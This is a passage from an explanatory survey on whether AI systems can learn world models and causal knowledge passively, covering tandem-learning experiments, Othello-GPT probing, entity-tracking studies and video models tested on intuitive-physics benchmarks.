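Researchers can match two networks far more closely than two kittens. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled an experiment on Held and Hein's kitten study. An active network played a video game, and a passive network with the same design learned from those games, using the same data in the same order. The two differed only in the random numbers they started with. The experimenters occasionally let the passive network play, only to measure its skill.

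Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for its active twin. After 100 million steps of training, the two networks rated different moves as best in more than three-quarters of situations, on average.

For example, suppose the game is to deliver tea. A trip at a walk earns 8 points on average, and a trip at a run earns 3 because the tea spills. Each network estimates how many points each action will earn and picks the action with the higher estimate. The active network happens to start with a low estimate for running, so it almost never runs. The passive network happens to start with an estimate of 10 for running, and the active network's data contain hardly any runs to correct it, so the passive network runs as soon as it gets to play. If it had been learning from its own trips, it would have run early on, spilled the tea and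 lowered its estimate.

Unlike an active learner, a passive one sees the results of another learner's mistakes instead of its own. Ostrovski and colleagues found support for this explanation of the gap between them by varying the data. The passive network did better relative to the active one when the active one made more random moves. A larger store of past games also helped the passive network a little.

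They also tested a passive network that started out skilled. They trained a network until it played well, made a copy, and stopped training the original. The original kept playing while the copy learned from the original's games. Although the copy started with the same skill, it rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games. The exception they mention is Pong, which has only three actions and often lets a player recover from a bad one.

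None of these networks had a body, so the difference between acting and watching found in the kittens can appear without one. This undermines the kitten experiment as an argument for bodies. But the passive networks' failure doesn't prove that watching can never be enough, because that failure depends on how these networks estimate the value of actions they have seldom seen.

### Keeping the data the same for agents with world models

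An agent with an explicit world model might avoid the problem, because the facts about how tea moves don't depend on who is carrying it. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple games. The agents used DreamerV3, a method that trains a network to predict the results of actions, then uses those predictions to train the agent to act.

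An active agent collected data by acting. A tandem agent learned from the same data in the same order, and a passive agent had all the data from the start. In tasks with a simulated body, all three agents had the same body. The tandem and passive agents lacked only the choice of actions during training.

The passive and tandem agents usually did worse than the active agent. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. A typical place on its route appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with about 55 times for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. The agents that only watched wandered into parts of the maze that their data hardly covered. Their world models predicted badly there, which led to further bad moves.

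Chen and colleagues trace the problem to practising inside a flawed model. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the agent learns to go there. An active agent then goes there in the actual environment, finds no reward and corrects the model, whereas an agent that can't act keeps practising for a reward that doesn't exist.

A bad world model explained only part of the tandem agent's poorer performance. In another test, the tandem agent had an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step of training, but it still performed worse, slightly in some tasks and much worse in others. So an agent can have the same causal model as a more successful agent and still learn to use it badly.

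Adding a small amount of its own experience, about 10%, to the recorded data brought the passive agent up to the active agent's level. When Chen and colleagues let it act only where its world model seemed to be failing, it needed about 6% of this experience on average.

Better recordings also helped. When the active agent explored instead of trying to score points, passive agents trained on its data generally outperformed it. On the hardest tasks, pure exploration wasted too much time on irrelevant places, so mixing exploration with pursuit of the task worked better. Passive agents also learned less from skilled performances alone than from a mixture of good and bad attempts, because experts seldom show what happens when things go wrong.

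*Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) compares the riding kittens with robots that learn from recordings of a human operator. The robots have one advantage, since the recordings can include the operator's commands as well as the view, but the robots still can't try an action of their own and see what it does.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Recordings of experiments might be even more useful than recordings of exploration. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network trained only on recorded interventions could go on to investigate something new. They compare this to learning to be a scientist by reading a textbook.

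In the first task, each episode contained five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best intervention. The network learned to predict the expert's actions without taking any itself during training.

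The recordings left out every system in which D affected E, directly or indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The network set the variables one by one, as the expert would have, and found the link. It then used the link to score close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched four simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far or relying on correlations.

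The network had therefore learned a procedure for finding causes, not just a list of them. When a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, it also learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations that the recordings had never shown. But it still had to intervene in the new system, because observing it was not a substitute.

In the door game, imitating experts misled the model because the experts had information that the records didn't show. Lampinen and colleagues' expert, by contrast, starts each episode without knowing the causal links and discovers them through experiments that are all in the recording. A network that repeats the experiments gets the same information, so it can safely choose as the expert would. The expert also tries every relevant variable, which gives the network the wide coverage that the passive game-players lacked.

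Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these features counted in each episode. The network earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in that feature. It could first use a magic wand to change an object and test a guess about which feature counted. During training, it also had to predict short explanations in English, such as that shape was the feature that counted and that this object was the only square one. Without the explanations, it learned less readily.

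In another test, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture. An explanation can thus supply causal information that passive data lack, but only if its writer knew which feature mattered, because a network that had learned a wrong explanation would have followed it.

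Lampinen and colleagues also tried a version of the wand task on Chinchilla, a language model that had learned only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which two of the three features mattered, and then a case where the third did. It could transfer the strategy to the new feature only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. This is some evidence that a model can learn to run experiments from people's written descriptions of them, and not only to repeat their results.

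These experiments used small environments with a handful of variables and unlimited expert recordings. Lampinen and colleagues warn against reading their results as a case for passive learning. They note that active learning is often much more effective for people, animals and machines, and they expect systems with some active training to develop more reliable causal strategies.

### Separating the body from the choice

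In most of these experiments, the learners differed in who chose the actions, not in their bodies. Every kitten had a body, none of the Atari networks did, and the agents within each of Chen and colleagues' tasks had the same simulated body. Choosing the actions made a difference in the machine experiments, where the researchers could hold the data fixed, but its importance for the kittens remains uncertain because of the doubts about attention.

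A learner that chooses its actions can find out about the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Recordings can replace much of this experience if they cover enough mistakes. The learner can also run a test when it doesn't know what causes what, though written reports can replace some of this testing if someone has already done it.

The cases of people born without sight or arms come closer to testing the role of the body itself, but these people differ from a program in many other ways. A cleaner test would give two networks the same camera view of a mug of tea on a table. One would move the mug with a robot arm that it could sense and control joint by joint. The other would type a request such as "tilt it ten degrees", and a separate machine would carry it out. Both would choose their own experiments, run the same number of them and see the results. If the network with the arm still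 learned more about when tea spills, the advantage would have to come from the arm and what the network could sense through it.

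## What tests find in models trained on text

Language models first learn from text, without handling objects or running experiments. Researchers test whether they can still keep track of where a mug is as a story unfolds by asking them questions or by looking for the mug's location in the numbers inside the network.

A model may answer correctly because it saw similar stories in training, and a network may contain information that never affects its output. The most convincing studies therefore change the information inside the network and check whether the answers change to match.

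### What counts as a world model inside a network

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to work out a fact from the activations, such as whether the mug is in the box.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes conditions for saying that a network has a world model. A simple probe, often just a weighted sum of the network's activations, must be able to recover the state of the world. The probe must be simple because a complicated one might compute the mug's location itself from traces of the text.

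They call the world model "learned" only if an equally simple probe can't get the same fact directly from the input. They call it "emergent" only if the fact isn't obvious from the output either. For example, if developers train a network to name the mug's location, we would expect to find the location just before the answer. They call the world model "causal" if changing it changes the output as the same change in the world would.

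They illustrate this with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit showed whether the reviewer liked the product. The network wrote favourable reviews when the researchers held that unit at one and unfavourable reviews when they held it at zero.

This definition is stricter in one way than the one in Richens and colleagues' theorem. A huge table of correct moves could meet the theorem's definition, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't want to call a lookup table for noughts and crosses a model of the game. This definition is also weaker in another way, because it covers only the current state of the world, while a causal world model also covers the effects of actions.

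The condition that the input mustn't already give the answer away is easy to overlook. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes could read the coordinates of named places from the language model Llama 2. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint, checked how much of this came from the spelling of the names. Short runs of letters alone explained 61% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. Garg compares this floor with a ceiling, the most that anyone could predict from the full input:

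share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For places in the world and in the United States, the published probes recovered 63–77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, so the model contained a good deal of geography that couldn't be inferred from the spelling of the names. But for places in New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, so those probes are no evidence that the model contained a street map.

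The text also limits how well a probe can do. If a story leaves out whether the carer put the mug in the box, even a perfect reader can't know. A probe that does badly on such stories may do so because the text lacks the information, not because the model has a gap.

### Othello-GPT

In the best-known study of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network called Othello-GPT on transcripts of games of Othello. Players take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must enclose a straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour.

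The transcripts listed only the squares where players placed discs, not which discs flipped. The network had to predict a legal next move without the rules or a picture of the board.

After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could hardly have memorised the games. When Li and colleagues trained a new network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

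They then tested whether the network represented the board by training a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Probes that used only weighted sums got more than 20% of squares wrong. Slightly more complex probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the low error rate seemed to come mostly from what the network had learned.

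Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by editing it. If the probe classified a disc as white, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They repeated this in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original colour, and then let the network finish its prediction.

If the edited board has ten legal moves, the researchers take the network's ten most probable moves and count the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the edits, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 on the edited boards. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from a transcript.

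The more complex probes might have computed the board themselves instead of finding it in the network, a doubt that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by testing whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. This is a more natural way for the network to store the board, because its task is always to find moves for whoever plays next. Simpler probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, had classified just 75% of squares correctly by colour, but classified more than 99% correctly by player. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's stored board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors.

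Garg's later check supports them. A program that records who placed each disc but ignores all flips labels 80% of squares correctly as black or white, compared with 74% for the simple probe. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the program gets 81% and the simple probe gets 99%. The network must therefore keep track of the flips, which aren't recorded in the transcripts.

The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes identified the legal moves before the layer where that representation was fully correct. This became more common as the board filled up, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough. For example, an empty square surrounded by the opponent's discs is probably a legal move.

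In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that short rules about the board accurately described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. For example, a unit might be active when a certain diagonal makes a move to a certain square legal. When the researchers switched off the units for one pattern, the probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 if that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 if a different one did. The units affected the prediction, but the drop was only partial, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

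Othello-GPT is strong evidence against the claim that a learner trained on sequences of symbols can learn only how those symbols relate to each other. It learned passively, without a body, and still built a record of a state that its input never shows, and this record controls its output. (Whether the record is *about* a board is the question of grounding.) But Othello is a very favourable case, because the rules never change, every move is in the transcript, and the moves completely determine the board.

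### Objects that move between containers

For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote a program that generates short stories in which someone tidies a room. In a typical story, a woman puts a key in a basket and later moves it to a box. The simplest stories have one object that stays in its first container, and the hardest have four objects and four containers.

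In one study, 48 people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When they had to write the answer, their accuracy fell from 87% with one object to 65% with three. Two language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to 100% for every number of objects tested. Both have about 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

Smaller models got worse as the stories became more complicated, much as people did. Drożdż and Heilbron gave each model a correct and an incorrect continuation and checked to which it assigned the higher probability. Between the simplest and hardest stories, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for a model with one billion parameters and by 7 points for one with 13 billion. A model with 410 million parameters still did about as well as people overall.

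A model might answer that a key is in a box because keys and boxes often appear together in text. To rule this out, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel", or with things that don't fit in a box, such as a volcano. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, but their accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points.

How researchers pose the question also affects the result. Extra training on following instructions improved some models by up to 52 points when they had to write the answer, but didn't help them choose between two continuations. The versions without this training apparently tracked the objects but failed at answering questions. In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found that even text-trained models with up to 175 billion parameters failed a similar test with numbered boxes, but that doesn't necessarily mean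 the models couldn't track the objects.

The success has limits too. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron give, the sentence describing an object's last move also names its final container, so a model could answer correctly by finding that sentence and copying the container. Nobody in these stories carries a container to another room with the object inside. That happens to the mug of tea, and the reader has to infer a move that no sentence mentions.

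In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to see how they track objects. The researchers gave the models descriptions of seven numbered boxes, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The models then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

The model might update a list of all the boxes after each instruction, or it might collect the relevant information only once the question specifies a box. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the final "the" in CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model. The probes identified whether a given object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When used to identify which box each mentioned object was in, they were right less than 30% of the time. The model had no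 complete list at that point, and the researchers found no sign that it worked through the instructions in order from layer to layer.

Nayebi's memory theorem is consistent with this, because a language model can look back at the whole text when it answers a question. Othello-GPT probably tracks the full board because every next move depends on it. In a story about boxes, most of the next words don't depend on what is in each box, so training does less to make the model keep a list of the contents.

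However, collecting the answer at the end causes mistakes. When an instruction removes an object, the model attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object's name. This tag makes the name less likely to appear in the answer, but doesn't specify which box the object was removed from. The original test couldn't reveal this fault because each object appeared in only one box.

Tang and colleagues used the fault to predict new errors. They described putting a pill in each of two boxes and removing one pill, then asked about the other box. CodeLlama wrongly left out the remaining pill 56% of the time, and the larger Llama 3.1 27%. A model with this fault might read that someone had taken the medicine out of the cupboard and conclude that there was no medicine in the tea.

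In another test, the researchers removed an object and then put it back in a different box. CodeLlama failed to mention the object 62% of the time, but Llama 3.1 failed only 1% of the time. When a model had left out the second pill, erasing the tag made the model include it in about three-quarters of cases, so the tag was causing most of these errors.

Probes can also recover from the models which box an instruction refers to, but less accurately as instructions accumulate. This may be one reason models do better when they write out intermediate steps, since each step then depends on a shorter stretch of text. Both models date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates don't show how often current models make these mistakes. The method is still useful because it found errors that ordinary test scores alone would not have revealed.

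A model can also track changes by combining them. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes models trained to follow a series of rearrangements, like following a ball under shuffled cups. Some learned to combine neighbouring moves into larger ones, layer by layer. If the first move swaps cups 1 and 2 and the next swaps cups 2 and 3, together they make one rearrangement of all three cups. The network can combine other pairs of moves at the same time, so it needs far fewer layers than moves. It is an open question whether models use this method for ordinary stories.

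### Good directions from an incoherent map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a clearer failure in networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always produced legal turns, and probes could usually read the taxi's current junction from the activations. Yet Drożdż and Heilbron describe the networks' map of the city as spatially incoherent.

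Checking only the next turn can hide this. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and any column is legal until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random will make legal moves for much of the game without tracking anything. Vafa and colleagues devised two measures that check longer sequences.

The first, sequence compression, compares two journeys that reach the same junction by different streets and have the same destination. Both taxis can take the same routes from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept exactly the same continuations for both.

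The second measure, sequence distinction, tests whether the network finds the sequences of turns that distinguish one junction from another. For example, two taxis whose journeys have reached different junctions might both be able to turn left, but only one could then turn right. The network should accept "left, then right" for that taxi and reject it for the other.

The networks trained on efficient routes did badly on both measures. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted the networks' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. These errors meant that the networks often couldn't find a valid way to the destination if the researchers forced a few unexpected turns during a journey.

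A network trained on random routes did much better on both measures and on detours. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that passive agents learn more from exploration than from skilled performances. Othello-GPT may have benefited in the same way, since it was trained on games of random moves. A version trained on championship games made illegal moves about 5% of the time, although it also had far fewer games to learn from.

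In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained it on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict where each planet would go next. Then they used a test they call an inductive bias probe, in which they gave the network a small amount of training on a new task and looked at how it generalised.

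Suppose we apply the idea to a model trained on many stories about mugs. We invent a label, "blick", for stories that end with the mug in the box, and train the model on a few labelled examples. If the model organises stories by where the mug is, it should give the same label to two differently worded stories that both end with the mug in the box, and it should be able to give different labels to two nearly identical stories that end with the mug in different places. The probe measures both tendencies over many small training sets. A model that groups stories by wording instead will get new cases wrong, even if it could already continue every story well.

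For the orbits, the new task was to predict the forces on the planets. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples, but this one generalised badly. The formula that best described its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

The network could still have learned something about planets. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits before Newton explained them, and someone can predict a planet's next position from its recent path without knowing about forces. Training did not push the network to learn more than its task required. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on Othello, which tended to generalise from the set of legal next moves rather than the whole board.

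All of these were small networks trained on one kind of sequence. A frontier model's training data also includes physics textbooks and street guides, so it might do well on the same tasks for other reasons. The studies show that a network can predict accurately without a correct model of what lies behind the data. Finding the right location with a probe doesn't prove that a network has a correct model either, since the taxi networks passed that test without having one.

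### Known causes and invented ones

When a language model correctly says that tipping a mug spills the tea, it may be repeating what many people have written. To test whether it can infer causes, researchers need questions whose answers nobody has written down.

One way is to use invented words. Suppose a model is told that daxes cause both wugs and feps, and that nothing else links wugs to feps. The probabilities are the same as in the kitchen, with daxes in place of the carer's hurry, wugs in place of the light and feps in place of spills. How likely is a fep if someone produces a wug? The answer is 0.26. A model that answers 0.65 has given the correlation instead of the effect of producing a wug. Nothing about wugs in its training text can help, although it may have learned the method from textbook problems, much as Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to experiment from recordings.

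In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave language models descriptions of correlations among a few variables and asked which causal claims followed. The models did little better than chance. Extra training on such questions helped, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. Developers have long since replaced those models, so their scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. Renaming the variables is still a good way to test whether a model has learned a method or just familiar wording.

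Counterfactual questions require one more step than questions about interventions. Suppose the amount of tea spilled, in millilitres, is the carer's speed multiplied by a number that depends on how full the mug is. For a question about an intervention, the model might be told that this number is 3 and asked how much tea spills if someone sets the speed to 1. The answer is 3 ml. For a counterfactual question, the model might be told only that the speed was 2 and that 6 ml spilled, then asked how much would have spilled at a speed of 1. It first has to work out that the number was 3, then keep that number fixed while changing the speed.

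In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues used short computer programs to compare the two kinds of question. Models then among the strongest, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, were considerably less accurate on the counterfactual ones. Both companies have since released stronger models, so this gap may have narrowed. Testing the two kinds separately is still useful because a single score for "causal reasoning" would hide any difference between them.

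In questions like these, the text gives the model either the causal rule or the data it needs. Someone has already decided to measure speed and fullness. A carer who notices tea on the floor has to work out for herself what to measure, perhaps by walking more slowly the next day.

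## What tests find in models trained on video

A video of the carer shows how fast she walks, how full the mug is and where the tea lands. It also shows the curtains and the wallpaper, with no labels showing which details matter. A model trained on video has to learn from the footage alone that some patches of colour belong to a mug, and that the mug is still there once the lid hides it. It can't lift the lid to check. If it still learns object permanence, then learning it requires neither a body nor taking actions.

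### Three ways to predict a video

Developers hide part of a video and train a network to predict it. In pixel reconstruction, which VideoMAE uses, the network predicts the colours of the missing pixels. If the hidden part shows steam rising from a mug of tea, the network has to predict every swirl, even though the swirls are irrelevant to where the mug is.

Latent prediction avoids this. V-JEPA, a model from Meta in the same family as LeJEPA, has two networks. The encoder turns the visible patches of a video into lists of numbers, and the predictor estimates the lists for the hidden patches. A slowly updated copy of the encoder sees the whole video and produces the lists that the predictor is trained to match. This trains the encoder to keep what can be predicted, such as the mug's position, and drop what can't, such as the steam.

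Cosmos, from the chip company NVIDIA, predicts video much as a language model predicts text. A separate program compresses the video into tokens from a vocabulary of 64,000, and the network predicts each token from the earlier ones.

### Measuring a network's surprise

In a violation-of-expectation test, researchers measure a network's prediction error because they can't time how long it looks at something. The network receives the first frames of a video and predicts what follows, and the researchers calculate how far the prediction is from what actually follows. They repeat this along the video and usually average the errors.

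Suppose that in two videos a mug goes behind a screen and the screen then drops. The mug is still there in the first video but has vanished in the second. If the network's average error is 0.31 for the first video and 0.36 for the second, it gets this pair right. Its score is the share of pairs in which the impossible video has the higher error, so guessing would give 50%.

A network might get this pair right only because it predicts an empty table less accurately than a mug. IntPhys, a set of test videos first released in 2018, controls for this by using four videos for each scene. In the mug example, nothing would go behind the screen in the other two videos, so the empty table would be the possible ending and the mug the impossible one. A network that always predicts empty tables less accurately would get one pair right and the other wrong.

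### Success in simple scenes

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on three sets of videos without training it to judge what is possible. It got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2 and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. A V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of video still scored above chance on IntPhys.

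Some psychologists think people are born with basic expectations about objects. Garrido and colleagues argue that a machine doesn't need these built in, because it can acquire them by predicting ordinary video. Their result also counts against Piaget's view that object permanence requires action, if that view is meant to apply to all learners.

V-JEPA's success was uneven, though. Five smaller V-JEPA models averaged 86% on object permanence in IntPhys, compared with 51% for untrained networks. On GRASP, the same models were not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had changed colour, passed through something solid or behaved wrongly in a collision. So V-JEPA might detect that a mug had vanished but not that it had sunk through the table. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow contact between objects.

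For each model and property, they also chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best score. The results therefore show the best each model could do, which may be better than a user could expect without knowing the answers. The models had also learned from different videos, so latent prediction itself may not explain the difference in their scores.

### Failure in realistic scenes

Several of the same researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a video game engine to make 1,416 realistic videos with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and objects that stay out of sight for longer. In some videos, the camera turns away from an object and then back. The videos test whether a model expects objects to continue to exist, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another.

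| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latent representations | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent representations | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | Next video token | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

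Even these low scores overstate the models' ability. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Tossing a coin for each of the 506 pairs would typically give a best score of about 54% over twelve tries. The held-out set is a fairer test because each model had only one run. Coin tosses would match V-JEPA 2's score there about 5% of the time and Gemini's about 1%, so both models may have picked up something, but very little.

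People also had the harder task, because they judged each video by itself, while V-JEPA 2 only had to show a higher error for one video in a pair.

Bordes and colleagues think memory demands are an important reason for the drop. The video models could process only a limited number of frames at a time, and most of the multimodal models did worse when given more frames. But the moving camera can't be the whole explanation, since the models did almost as badly when the camera stayed still.

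### Later scores and the case for adding action

Training on video from a child's point of view didn't help. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52% in the same study. A model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%.

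Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by relating what they see to how they move, and that models may therefore need records of movement or action as well as video. This hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test it, because none of their models received any record of the children's movements. The experiment varied the amount and kind of video and the type of network. The children's cameras also ran for only about two hours a week, so the training video captured a tiny part of what a child sees.

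A network might contain information about physics that its prediction errors don't reveal. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports using probes to look for such information in several models, including diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. The probes classified 55–68% of individual IntPhys 2 videos correctly. These scores aren't comparable with V-JEPA 2's 57.5%, because the probes were trained on examples labelled possible or impossible, while the prediction-error test uses no such training. Even with this training, the probes did far worse than people.

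Multimodal language models lose some information between processing a video and answering questions about it. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested several of these models on GRASP, and none scored above 54%. The image-processing part of the network often distinguished possible from impossible videos, but the language part didn't use this information. On IntPhys 2, probes found nothing useful in either part. So a wrong answer about the mug doesn't always mean that a model failed to detect what happened, though in realistic scenes the tested models seem to have missed it from the start. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may score differently.

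### Looking for the ball inside the prediction

A benchmark score doesn't reliably show why a model succeeds or fails. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that a score can't fully separate knowledge of physics from a general ability to predict how videos continue. Prediction error is also a rough measure of surprise. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed films of magic tricks to V-JEPA 2, and its error followed the amount of movement on screen, not the moments people found surprising.

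They therefore examined what the predictor puts in the hidden region. They made simple animated scenes in which a ball moves along a row, withheld the patches along its path from a certain moment on, and had the predictor fill them in. The encoder then processed two complete versions of the scene, one in which the ball continues and one in which it vanishes. These differ only in the hidden region, so the test is whether the prediction for that region is closer to the version with the ball or the one without.

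Xie and Alanwar call the result the predictor's "belief" that the ball is present. A belief of 0.92 means the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes, not that the network was 92% confident.

For the ViT-H version of V-JEPA 2, the belief was 0.92 just after the ball went out of sight and had fallen to 0.00 after another 0.27 seconds. Two other sizes of the model lost the ball almost as fast. ViT-H did better with a ball that had stopped, but from about half a second on it kept the ball in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last view of that ball would have kept it in about 97%.

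These figures make the loss look more complete than it was. Xie and Alanwar also placed each prediction on a scale from 0, the version without the ball, to 1, the version with it. After 0.27 seconds, the prediction for the moving ball was at 0.48, just below the halfway point, so most of the scenes counted as "absent". Scenes that never contained a ball scored 0.14, so a trace of the ball remained. The score for the moving ball then fell slowly, to 0.33 after almost three seconds. Whether such a trace counts as object permanence depends on what the rest of the system can do with it. An agent that acted on the closer of the two versions would behave as though the ball had gone.

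### A ball in a box

In another of their tests, an opaque box closes over the ball, either moves or stays put, and then opens. The moving box resembles the example of the carer taking the mug to another room. When a moving box opened after about half a second, ViT-H's belief score for the ball being inside was 0.05, and after two seconds it was 0.00.

Three and a half seconds after the ball disappeared, a probe could identify what was in the closed box with at least 91% accuracy, using the encoder's outputs for patches that showed only the outside of the box. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it can combine the view of the closed box with earlier frames that show the ball. This result therefore doesn't show that it could remember the ball from one clip to the next. The same kind of probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs after half a second and in none after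 that.

One possible explanation is that the predictor fills a gap using the surrounding image instead of earlier frames. If wallpaper is visible on both sides of a hidden patch, more wallpaper is usually a good guess. Xie and Alanwar tested this by also hiding 90% of the rest of the scene, which is roughly how much V-JEPA's training hides. The moving ball then stayed in ViT-H's predictions for 1.1 seconds, but it still disappeared quickly from those of the other two sizes. In another test, they let the ball reappear at the end of the gap, and the prediction changed only for the moment just before it reappeared.

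The fault isn't inherent in latent prediction. When Xie and Alanwar trained one of the smaller models further on natural video, with the same kind of masks as before, it continued to represent a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. They don't know which difference from the original training was responsible.

Models trained on other kinds of prediction did no better on the moving box. VideoMAE retained almost nothing, even without a box. Cosmos retained a ball in a stationary box but not in a moving one. It rated a ball as more likely in a moving box that had closed over one than in a box that had always been empty. But its rating was just as high, or higher, when the ball had rolled out of the picture while the box was closing. Seeing a ball earlier apparently raised its rating for a ball somewhere in the scene, without linking the ball to the box. In the carer's kitchen, this would be like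 expecting tea somewhere in the house because there had been a mug of it earlier.

### Three thousand training steps

Xie and Alanwar then kept the encoder fixed and trained the ViT-H predictor for 3,000 steps on animated scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The predictor had to predict the inside of the opened box. With the ball hidden for half a second, the belief score for a ball in the box rose from 0.05 before this training to 1.00 afterwards, and it stayed at 1.00 for all the hiding times they tried. The score was 0.00 for boxes that had never held a ball, so the predictor hadn't just learned to put a ball in every box.

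The same training raised ViT-H's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the model scored higher because it had learned that objects stay in boxes, Xie and Alanwar trained other copies on scenes made in the same way but without the exercise about the inside of the box. In one version the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random place in each frame.

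| Extra training | Belief: ball in a closed box | Belief: moving ball after 1.07 seconds | IntPhys score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 or less | 0.03 | 84.2% |
| Box exercise | 1.00 | Not reported | 93.3% |
| Objects move, no box exercise | 0.30 or less | 0.88 | 94.3% |
| Nothing moves | 0.30 or less | 0.18 | 93.8% |
| Objects jump at random | 0.30 or less | 0.58 | 88.7% |

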